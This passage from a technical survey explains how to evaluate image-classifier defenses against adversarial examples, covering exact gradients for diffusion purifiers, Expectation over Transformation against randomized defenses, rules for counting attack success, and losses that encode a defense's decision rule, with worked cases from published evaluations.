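The baseline attack in *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looked weaker than it was for a similar reason: its supposedly exact gradients came from faulty code. The paper argued that averaging gradients over all purifications misleads the attack, and proposed concentrating on the vulnerable ones. The baseline left DiffPure with 37 percent robust accuracy when any misclassification in ten purifications counted as a success for the attack. The corrected version by Kassis and colleagues left it with 17 percent. Some of this difference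 may come from the optimizer, since the baseline used PGD and the corrected version used AutoAttack.

An evaluator can catch such errors by comparing the checkpointed gradient with ordinary backpropagation on a purifier short enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues made sure that their gradients agreed with exact ones to within about 10⁻⁶. They then ran BPDA and the exact-gradient attack on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications:

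| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93 percent | 86 percent | 42 percent |
| A purifier with discrete diffusion steps | 91 percent | 76 percent | 35 percent |
| An energy-based purifier | 85 percent | 50 percent | 6 percent |

The energy-based purifier, the one with 1,500 steps, repeatedly nudges the image toward what a trained network scores as natural. Du and colleagues retrained it with smoother activation functions to make its gradient usable, so the 6 percent figure doesn't strictly apply to the original. But BPDA left the two versions at similar accuracies, 50 and 54 percent, so the original is probably not much stronger.

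DiffPure seems to retain some robustness at this budget. Kassis and colleagues measured 39 percent with a majority vote over ten purifications. This is close to the 42 percent above, although they used a different classifier and attack. Both figures are below the 53 percent average of the robustly trained models that Bunzel tabulated.

Kassis and colleagues lowered accuracy to about 3 percent with low-frequency changes, which spread smoothly over many neighbouring pixels and are harder for the added noise to hide. Their attack limits the change to the image by a perceptual measure and doesn't stay within the 8/255 limit, so it doesn't refute a claim about that limit.

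Some newer purifiers have been tested against these stronger attacks. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion model with 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients, and uses the surrogate process where full gradients aren't feasible. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier, which optimizes the image instead of only denoising it, is substantially more robust to the low-frequency attack than a recent version of DiffPure, whose robustness falls to zero. But that attack was designed for ordinary diffusion purifiers, so the result doesn't show how TARO would do against an attack built around its own optimization.

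## Attacking defenses that use randomness

If a defense makes random choices, an attacker can compute an exact gradient and still step in the wrong direction, because the gradient is exact only for one set of choices.

### Expectation over Transformation

Let r stand for all the random choices in one run, and f_r for the classifier that results. The attacker can't predict which r the defense will draw, so a sensible goal is an image with a high loss on average:

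$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x'), y)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from a sample:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x'),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f_r(x'),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} L(f_{r_i}(x'),y)$$

EOT replaces the ordinary gradient with this estimate. At every step, the attacker draws n new values of r, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average to take a normal PGD step. If part of the defense has no useful gradient, the attacker can use BPDA to get one for each draw.

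*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) developed EOT for physical objects, where the randomness comes from camera angles, lighting and camera noise. An image classifier labeled the paper's 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photos.

In their 2018 study of nine conference defenses, Athalye and colleagues used EOT against stochastic activation pruning. This defense randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its proposers had tested it only with a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one, and fixed a numerical problem that made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

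### How many draws an attack needs

The number of draws an attack needs depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging n draws leaves the mean at 0.1 and shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√n. The average then has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

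| Draws per step | Chance that the sign is right | Net progress in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 percent | 8 steps |
| 10 | 62 percent | 25 steps |
| 40 | 74 percent | 47 steps |
| 100 | 84 percent | 68 steps |
| 400 | 98 percent | 95 steps |

The last column assumes that the mean gradient stays the same and the pixel doesn't reach the edge of its permitted range. With one draw per step, the pixel makes 8 steps of progress on average, but random variation typically shifts it by about 10 steps in either direction. Taking the sign makes this worse, because a pixel whose gradient is almost pure noise moves as far at each step as any other.

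A long attack averages out some of the randomness, because errors in different steps partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues think this is why 500 steps of plain PGD worked better than AutoAttack against the defense that combines random noise with an ensemble of inner layers. On CIFAR-100, the defense's accuracy was 34.6 percent under PGD and 47.9 percent under AutoAttack.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports that a randomized defense appears more effective the more its input gradient varies. Evaluators would see the same pattern if the noise weakened their attacks without making the model more robust, so they should keep increasing the number of random draws per gradient estimate until accuracy stops falling, just as they do with the number of attack steps.

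### Why new draws have to come at every step

An attack that reuses the same random draws can fail against random resizing and padding. This defense, from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), enlarges a 299-pixel square image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros, giving 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with an adversarially trained model, the defense came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

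Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would consider every pattern at once, but called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. They tested three weaker attacks, which used no pattern, one fixed pattern or a small fixed set of patterns. Under the strongest of the three, the classifier still correctly labeled 32.8 percent of the images it had originally labeled correctly.

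Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on a fixed set of patterns had overfitted to that set. When they used EOT with new patterns at each step, accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 0.031. The classifier gave every image the label they chose, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. They didn't need to try all 12,528 patterns, probably because many differ by only a pixel or two. Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially large number of random choices may not make a defense exponentially harder to attack.

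Averaging can also come too late. Mixup Inference, the defense that blends each input with other images, averages the logits z of 15 mixtures:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} z(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k)$$

Each s_k is a random image that the classifier assigns to a different class from x. The strongest base model was adversarially trained and kept 42.5 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without the mixing. With the mixing, the proposers reported 63.4 percent against an attacker who ignored the defense and about 57 percent against their adaptive attack, which averaged several finished perturbations.

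Averaging the finished perturbations from several runs works poorly because each step of an attack starts where the last one ended. If the early steps are mostly noise, the later gradients are computed at the wrong points, and averaging the end points can't correct that. Averaging can also waste the perturbation budget, since a pixel that ends at +ε in half the runs and at −ε in the other half is left unchanged.

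Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all 15 mixtures, picking new images at each step. Fifty steps of size 1/255 reduced accuracy to 43.9 percent at a budget of 8/255, only 1.4 points above the base model. They didn't need to add EOT because the defense already averages over 15 draws, so its gradient does too. The 1.4-point gap might shrink further with restarts, which they skipped because the mixing made each run take a lot of compute.

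Restarting a failed attack, as in the original evaluation of ME-Net, doesn't fix noisy gradients either, because each new run has the same problem.

Restarts can also make an attack look better than it is. Suppose an attacker runs ten restarts and tests each resulting image once. If the defense misclassifies each image on 20 percent of runs, at least one image will look successful 89 percent of the time. The attacker should choose the best candidate and then test it again with new draws of the defense's randomness.

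### Counting success when the answer varies

For a randomized defense, robust accuracy depends on how many times the evaluator runs the defense on each image and how many errors count as a success. The table shows how often an attack would count as successful under three rules:

| Chance of error in one run | Wrong at least once in ten | Wrong ten times in ten | Wrong in a majority of very many runs |
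|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65 percent | Almost never | Almost never |
| 50 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent | About half the time |
| 90 percent | Almost always | 35 percent | Almost always |
| 99 percent | Almost always | 90 percent | Almost always |

The safest way to show that a randomized defense is broken is to count an adversarial example as successful only if the defense misclassifies it in ten runs out of ten, because luck is then an unlikely explanation. Under this rule, stochastic activation pruning still had less than 10 percent accuracy against perturbations of size 0.031, so its failure didn't depend on how Athalye and colleagues counted successes.

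Counting a single error as a successful attack is appropriate if the attacker can easily resubmit the same image. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a defense classifies an image correctly with probability p on each run, it is correct on all N independent runs with probability p^N.

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. In a test with 100 copies per vote, repeated attempts still reduced its accuracy below that of a version that used the same noise every time. This comparison assumes that the attacker chose the image without knowing the fixed noise. An attacker who knew the noise could design an image specifically for it.

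*Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a purifier based on an energy-based model, argues for judging a randomized defense by its average logits. Under this rule, the attacker must average enough runs to estimate those logits well before declaring success. The rule is fair if the deployed defense also averages that many runs. If the defense answers after a single run, users and attackers will see the errors that the average hides.

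Evaluators should apply whichever rule they choose to clean images as well, because randomized defenses such as the generative classifier can misclassify them by chance. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that their target had misclassified without an attack, since it might classify them correctly on the next run. They repeated every measurement ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

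### When to fix the random seed

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing the attack with the random seed fixed, so that the defense draws the same values every time. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the only obstacle, and the attack probably has a fault. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall.

An attack on a defense with a fixed seed may depend on that one random draw, so the accuracy measured this way is not the robust accuracy of the original defense. The final test must use the full defense with new draws.

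Lucas and colleagues fixed seeds to test whether randomness contributes to robustness. Randomized smoothing was equally robust with and without a fixed seed once it used about five noisy copies, and an energy-based purifier behaved almost the same either way. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 88 percent with fresh noise to 67 percent with a single noise pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored it to 88 percent.

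They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from its denoising. However, they attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD, and later attacks with correct gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 40 percent at 8/255. The 21-point difference may therefore measure how much fresh noise hindered this attack.

Without randomness, evaluators can also search a grid of points around an image and compare the results with PGD. Lucas and colleagues did this in slices of one to six dimensions, using the deterministic defense that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Of the images that any of their searches showed to be vulnerable, the grid search found 95 percent and one run of PGD found 63 percent. On an undefended model, the figures were 98 and 92 percent. This is evidence that the defense mainly made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients.

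### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the noisy ensemble of inner layers in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). The defense feeds the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise, and uses CrossMax to combine the layers' predictions. Attacks on this defense change the image in ways that people can recognize, such as adding features of the target class, and the paper presents this as a side effect of robustness.

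Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its released code. Accuracy fell from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, their strongest PGD attack lowered accuracy to 13.8 percent at 8/255, far below the accuracy under AutoAttack. They tested only 100 images from each dataset, and the results varied by two to three points between runs, but the drops are far larger than that.

Removing CrossMax while computing the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 22.2 percent. Adding EOT, which averages over the noise, had a modest effect, lowering it to 19.5 percent. The final drop came from more steps, a margin loss and up to 100 draws per step. In a separate test on 32 images, more draws helped up to about 100 but gave no consistent improvement after that.

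Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a serious bug in the first version of this attack. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. The attackers, who had originally reported near-zero accuracy for the defense, acknowledged the mistake and corrected their results. They now save the adversarial images to disk and check them with a separate script.

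Fort then attacked a stronger version of the defense within the correct budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected 13.8 percent because the two figures are for different models.

He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, they agreed with the model's wrong answers. If this were common, some of these attacks would break the assumption that the correct label stays the same. Two images and a restricted choice of labels are too little evidence to tell how common it is.

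### DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested their more recent defense, *DRIFT*, with BPDA and EOT. It places four small filters in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each run. They train the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which should weaken the signal an attacker gets by averaging them.

These are the reported accuracies at a budget of 4/255, in percent:

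| Classifier | No attack | PGD with BPDA and EOT | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 50.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0 | 53.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| DeiT-S | 82.4 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 |

Adding BPDA weakened the attack on all four classifiers. DRIFT's filters are fully differentiable, so replacing their gradients with the identity discards the information an attacker needs most. The 60 percent figure for ResNet-v2 therefore comes from an attack weaker than EOT alone.

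Expectation over transformation (EOT) suits a defense that chooses filters at random, but the attack used only five draws per step. When Guesmi and Shafique increased the number of draws for ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 57.6 percent with five draws to 44.4 percent with ten and 38.6 percent with 20. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so 38.6 percent probably still overstates the defense's robustness.

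If the choice of filter is the only randomness, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient with four passes through the network, one for each filter, instead of sampling. This takes less computation than five random draws, which include all four filters only 23 percent of the time.

The theory behind DRIFT also assumes an attacker weaker than a white-box one. Its main theorem bounds how well a perturbation designed for one filter transfers to the others, but a white-box attacker can design one perturbation for all four. If the four filters' loss gradients are orthogonal and equally long, a small step along their sum raises each filter's loss half as much as a step of the same L2 norm designed for that filter alone. Diverging gradients may therefore provide some real robustness, but they don't prevent a joint attack.

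The evaluation also lacks a fixed-seed test. Guesmi and Shafique report that perturbations made for one filter leave accuracy between 42.5 and 77.3 percent on the other three, but they don't report accuracy on the targeted filter. If attacks usually succeed against the filter they target, an attacker could target one filter and resubmit the same image until the defense selects that filter. With four equally likely filters, there is a 94 percent chance of this happening at least once in ten attempts.

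They checked for gradient masking and found that the gradients matched small measured changes in the loss and that the loss surface looked smooth. But the plot of that surface averaged 128 draws, about 25 times as many as the attack used, and followed random directions. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* shows that a neural network's loss changes little in random directions even when adversarial examples exist nearby.

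Their ablation is better evidence for the defense. When they trained the filters without the terms that separate the gradients, accuracy under the adaptive attack fell below 10 percent on all four classifiers. The separation clearly made this attack less effective, but we can't tell from a five-draw attack how much of the effect is robustness and how much is noise.

Applying BPDA and EOT therefore didn't tailor the attack to DRIFT. A tailored attack would use the true gradients of all four filters, concentrate on the filters that still classify the image correctly, and run until more steps and restarts stopped helping. Without such a test, we know only that DRIFT's robustness on these models is below 60 percent.

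### Whether randomness still raises the attacker's costs

Randomness can increase the computation an attack needs without stopping it. An attack with 100 draws per step needs about 100 times as much computation as one with a single draw. Defenders may count this as a benefit, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a model isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

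The case for randomness is stronger against attackers who can't compute gradients and have to learn from the system's outputs. These attackers compare the outputs for slightly different images, and random noise can hide the differences. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against such attacks, although an attacker who can keep retrying gains the advantage described above. A company that limits queries might reasonably use a randomized defense, but it should limit its claim to attackers without access to the model.

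Randomness can also force an attacker to make larger changes to the input. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. If no perturbation within the budget works across the whole range, the defense has gained real robustness that more computation won't overcome.

Randomized smoothing needs its noise because its mathematical guarantee depends on fresh random samples. For defenses without such a guarantee, Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible. If a defense does use randomness, its designers should also provide a deterministic version for evaluators to attack.

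## Writing a loss that encodes the defense's decision rule

A gradient only shows how to raise the loss. If raising the loss doesn't bring an image closer to beating the defense, exact gradients and careful averaging won't help. Attackers can usually avoid this mismatch by deriving the loss from the success condition they wrote down when they read the defense.

### From the success condition to a loss

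1. Write out exactly when the attack succeeds, including any threshold, vote or rejection rule.
2. Turn that condition into a quantity that is positive when the attack succeeds and negative when it fails.
3. Check that raising this quantity always helps.
4. Check that its gradient has a usable size from the start of the attack to the end.

Step 2 mostly consists of turning each condition in the defense's decision rule into a number that is positive when the condition holds. For "class t has a higher logit than class y", that number is the logit of t minus the logit of y. If two conditions must both hold, the attacker takes the smaller of their two numbers, which is positive only when both are. If either condition is enough, the attacker takes the larger. For a majority vote among three networks, the attacker can take the median of the three numbers, which is positive when at least two of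 them are.

Carlini and Wagner set the same requirement in 2016, with the sign reversed. Their loss had to be zero or below exactly when the classifier output the target class. One of their seven candidate losses didn't quite meet this requirement, because it stayed positive until the target's probability reached one half. With ten classes, the classifier can output the target class when its probability is only 0.3.

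The attacker can do step 3 without images, by making up outputs for the defense and looking for a pair in which the failed attack has the higher loss. If such a pair exists, the loss is inconsistent. Step 4 requires measuring the gradient on real images. A loss that fails only this step has the right maximum, but the attack may not reach it. Rescaling, more steps and restarts can help with a loss that is hard to optimize, but they don't fix an inconsistent one.

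### Losses that are hard to optimize

Two of Carlini and Wagner's candidate losses show how much gradient size can matter. Both measured the gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class, one in probabilities and the other in logits. Softmax doesn't change the order of the classes, so both losses reach zero on exactly the same images. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, the attack always succeeded with the logit loss, but succeeded only 44 to 74 percent of the time with the probability loss, depending on how it kept pixel values valid.

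Cross-entropy has a similar problem. Tramèr and colleagues note that the norm of its gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident, but can reach about 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. The norm of the margin loss's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

The effect of small gradients depends on the optimizer. Standard L∞ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so tiny gradients move the image as far as large ones. The detector that counts gradient steps came with a version of PGD that didn't take the sign. At a budget of 0.1, that version succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with cross-entropy and over 32 percent with the margin loss. The two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most.

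Gradient size also matters when an attacker averages gradients over a defense's random draws. A draw that leaves the classifier almost undecided can contribute 100,000 times as much to the average as one that leaves it confident, so the average mostly reflects the draws on which the defense is already close to failing.

Taking the sign doesn't help if the gradient has rounded to exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant can fix that. Another option is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change the DLR.

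No single loss is best for every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy and the margin loss in the same run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and pairing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39. These gains are small compared with how much an inconsistent loss can weaken an attack.

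### When a higher loss doesn't help

Suppose a defense has one detector for each class. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below zero. For one image, the detectors give 2 for the true class and 1 and −1 for two wrong classes. The attacker decides to maximize the highest wrong score, which starts at 1.

A perturbation that adds 3 to every score produces 5, 4 and 2. The loss has risen from 1 to 4, but the defense still predicts the true class. The targeted margin reveals the problem. For a target class t and detector scores h, it is

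$$m_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

With the first wrong class as the target, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1 before the change and 4 − 5 = −1 after it, so the attack has made no progress. The table adds a perturbation that does work:

| Scores (true class first) | Highest wrong score | Targeted margin | Defense's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | Correct |
| 5, 4, 2 | 4 | −1 | Correct |
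| 1.5, 2, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | Wrong |

An attack that maximizes the highest wrong score would choose the second row over the third, and a better optimizer would only make the same choice more reliably.

A positive margin m_t isn't enough for the attack to succeed. Scores of −3, −2 and −5 give a margin of 1, but the defense rejects the image because its highest score is below zero. With a rejection threshold τ, the attack succeeds if and only if the smaller of m_t and h_t − τ is positive.

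### Asymmetrical adversarial training

This example simplifies a defense from *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019), which trains one detector per class. The detector for cats learns to give high scores to unmodified cat images and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attack has perturbed those other images to raise their scores. The training is asymmetrical because it perturbs only the images of other classes.

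Two defenses use these detectors. The generative classifier predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The integrated classifier uses an ordinary network to choose a class, then uses that class's detector to accept or reject the image.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to withstand their attacks. It was simple, and Yin and colleagues had tested the detectors separately, written an adaptive attack for the whole system and counted successes correctly. The only fault Tramèr and colleagues found in the attack was its loss. Against the generative classifier, the attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Against the integrated classifier, it first fooled the ordinary network and then maximized that same score, although only the detector for the predicted class could reject the image. If the network predicted "dog", the attack could use its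 perturbation budget to raise the truck detector's score.

Yin and colleagues had found that, on CIFAR-10, this loss worked better against the generative classifier than cross-entropy or the margin loss, except when the threshold was low enough to accept over 90 percent of clean images. This makes sense because the hard part with a strict threshold is getting any wrong class's score above it, while with a lenient one the true class often passes too, so it matters more which class scores higher. Tramèr and colleagues tested the defense with a lenient threshold that rejected 5 percent of clean images.

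They chose a target class t in advance and used this loss:

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the generative classifier, m_t is the margin between detector scores. For the integrated classifier, it is the margin between the ordinary network's logits. The attack first makes t the predicted class by a small lead κ, so that the prediction doesn't easily flip back, and then raises the score of t's detector. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. These are the robust accuracies at 8/255:

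| Version | Original attack | Targeted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated classifier | 30 percent | 11 percent |
| Generative classifier | 55 percent | 37 percent |

Even this loss doesn't always rise as the attack improves. If the target's detector score is −5 when the margin reaches κ, the loss suddenly drops to −5. The drop doesn't disrupt PGD, which follows the gradient and never compares loss values. But the attacker has to choose the best image by testing candidates on the defense, not by looking for the highest loss.

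The results also point to a weakness in the training, which teaches the wrong classes' detectors to give perturbed images low scores but doesn't teach the true class's detector to give them high ones. The original loss left out the true class's score, so optimizing it did not target this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training all the detectors on each perturbed image.

Neither accuracy is close to zero, but Tramèr and colleagues stopped there because more steps and restarts barely improved the attack, and both the defense and the attack were simple. They also cited the detectors' interpretability, since maximizing a detector's score with no limit on the perturbation produces a recognizable image of its class.

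More steps and restarts can show that an attack has converged, but not that its loss was right. Yin and colleagues had run such checks on individual detectors. For one CIFAR-10 detector, increasing the attack from 40 to 500 steps lowered a standard measure of detection performance only from 0.923 to 0.920. The detector really was that hard to fool, but the check couldn't reveal a flaw in the loss for the full defense. Tramèr and colleagues could reasonably stop mainly because they had corrected the loss first. They left open whether a better attack could lower the accuracy further, especially for the generative classifier.

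### Multi-targeted attacks

The name "multi-targeted attack" comes from Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, although Carlini and Wagner had already attacked every wrong class and reported the easiest one. With a perfect optimizer, it would make no difference whether the attacker chose the class first or the image first:

$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \neq y}\, \big(z_t(x') - z_y(x')\big) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{x'}\, \big(z_t(x') - z_y(x')\big)$$

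The left side is the ordinary untargeted margin loss. Its gradient always points toward the wrong class that is currently highest-scoring, which may not be the one the attack can reach within the perturbation budget.

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount d between −0.03 and 0.03. Class B's logit minus the true class's logit is −0.10 + 2d, and for class C the difference is −0.20 − 8d. At the original image, B's logit is closer to the true class's, so an untargeted attack raises d. It stops at 0.03, where B's logit is still 0.04 below the true class's. An attack that targets C lowers d to −0.03, where C's logit is 0.04 above the true class's, so the attack succeeds.

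Random restarts would help too. C is the closer class when d is below −0.01, so a third of all random starts lead to C. Ten restarts would almost certainly include one of these, but finding a class that is closest in only a tiny part of the budget might take hundreds.

If the logits were linear functions of the pixels, as in this example, each targeted loss would have only one local maximum. The untargeted loss could have several, because it is the maximum of several linear functions. Real networks aren't linear, but Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example. Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which their attack is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and report that it often needs fewer steps than other versions of PGD.

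Their attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 44.03 percent at 8/255. Yin and colleagues had measured about 47 percent for that type of model with 20 steps of ordinary PGD. This gap of about three points suggests that most of the generative classifier's 18-point drop came from correcting the loss, not from trying nine classes, though the two models may respond differently. At 37 percent, the generative classifier also seems less robust than a model with ordinary adversarial training.

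The attacker also has to make the target class t score higher than every other class, because the integrated classifier's prediction determines which detector checks the image. With a plain classifier, it is enough for t to outscore the true class, since the prediction will then be wrong even if a third class scores highest.

A full multi-targeted attack runs once for each incorrect class, which means nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Against the asymmetrically trained detectors, the attack took 900 gradient steps per image instead of 100. Tramèr and colleagues used five random starts for each target against the defense with error-correcting codes, which brought the total to 45 runs per image.

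An evaluator can avoid many of these runs by trying an untargeted attack first and continuing only with the images the model still classifies correctly. If the untargeted attack fools the model on 80 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the number of targeted runs per image, averaged over all images, falls from nine to 1.8. Carlini and Wagner saved time on ImageNet by sampling 100 of the 1,000 classes. Tramèr and colleagues skipped the multi-targeted attack against the sparse Fourier transform defense because an untargeted attack was ten times faster and sufficient.

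Trying only one random target takes much less computation but can make a model look more robust than it is. On handwritten digits, one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed an average L2 perturbation of 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

### The Max-Mahalanobis center defense

When Tramèr and colleagues rescaled the nearest-target classifier's logits, its accuracy fell only from 24 to 18 percent. This classifier had both kinds of problem. It comes from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Before training, they fix a center μ for each class in the network's feature space. The centers are vectors of length 10, placed as far apart as possible. Training moves the features g(x) of each image toward its class's center, and the classifier picks the class whose center is nearest.

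This geometry explains why its largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centers is about 222. If the logits are negative squared distances and an image's features lie exactly on the correct center, the correct class has a logit of 0 and every other class has a logit of about −222. The softmax probability of a wrong class is then about 10⁻⁹⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by 100 would raise that probability to about 5 percent and give the attack a usable gradient.

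Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the distances directly. For each wrong class t, they minimized

$$\|g(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2$$

This multi-targeted attack brought accuracy below 0.5 percent at a budget of 0.031.

The new loss may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues write that the defense had not faced adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues had run PGD on these distances. Moving the features away from the correct center left 24.8 percent accuracy after 50 steps, and moving them toward one wrong center left 26.6 percent. An attack toward a single center therefore already fooled the classifier on most images, and trying all nine wrong centers could plausibly account for much of the remaining drop.

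Each of these distances is also an imperfect loss by itself. Consider three possible results of an attack:

| Squared distance to correct center | Squared distance to target center | Difference | Nearer center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 160 | −10 | Correct |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | Target |
| 70 | 80 | −10 | Correct |

An attack that moves away from the correct center would choose the first row, and an attack that moves toward the target would choose the third. Both fail. Only the difference between the two distances identifies the second row as the best. Because all the centers have the same length, this difference simplifies to

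$$\|g(x') - \mu_y\|_2^2 - \|g(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2 = 2\, g(x') \cdot (\mu_t - \mu_y)$$

The loss is positive exactly when the features are nearer to the target center than to the correct one. It is linear in the features, so its gradient with respect to them has the same size everywhere.

Pang and colleagues wrote that this loss was the best choice for causing a wrong label, but they used it only in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 0.17. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 images. Some of the attack's perturbations may have changed individual pixels by more than 8/255, but such a small average distance should have cast doubt on the 24.8 percent result.

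Minimizing the distance to the target center worked for Tramèr and colleagues, even though this loss isn't strictly consistent. It becomes reliable once the squared distance to the target center is below about 55, a quarter of the squared distance between centers (222), because no other center can then be nearer.

### An inconsistent loss that worked

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) classifies images by majority vote among three networks of different precision. Sen and colleagues had noticed that low-precision networks, which use only a few bits per number, seemed harder to attack but less accurate on clean images. They hoped that an ensemble would combine this robustness with the accuracy of higher-precision networks. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense with a simple first attack.

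The paper's own results gave little reason for confidence in the defense. With a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, PGD left the ensemble at 13.55 percent accuracy and a single full-precision network at 10.69 percent. The 15.2-point gain in the abstract is an average over PGD and three weaker attacks.

Sen and colleagues computed each gradient by averaging over only the networks that had voted for the winning class. This directs the attack at the networks it still has to fool. But once a network switches to a wrong class, it drops out of the average, and later steps may undo the switch.

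Tramèr and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy of all three networks' average probabilities, which doesn't encode a majority vote. Here are two cases with a correct class A and a wrong class B:

| Probability of A in each network | Average for A | Cross-entropy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.99 | A, so the attack fails |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.46 | B, so the attack succeeds |

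The failed attack has more than twice the loss of the successful one. A consistent loss would compute B's margin over A in each network and take the median, which is −0.10 for the failed attack and 0.10 for the successful one.

The simple loss still reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent. One likely reason is that probabilities can't fall below zero. In the first case, the third network gives A a probability of only 0.02, so the attack can gain almost nothing more from it. To raise the loss further, the attack has to lower A's probability on the two networks that still vote for A. Averaging logits wouldn't have this advantage, because the attack could keep increasing one network's logits indefinitely.

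The median may be harder to optimize because its gradient comes from one network at a time and can change abruptly when a different network becomes the median. An attacker may therefore do better with a smooth loss that closely approximates the defense's decision rule than with one that matches it exactly.

Even cross-entropy isn't strictly consistent when there are more than two classes, because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. An input that gets probability 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of nine others is classified correctly with a loss of 1.66, while an input that gets 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for one wrong class is misclassified with a loss of only 0.80. Cross-entropy usually works anyway, because lowering the correct class's probability tends to raise the probability of one particular wrong class.

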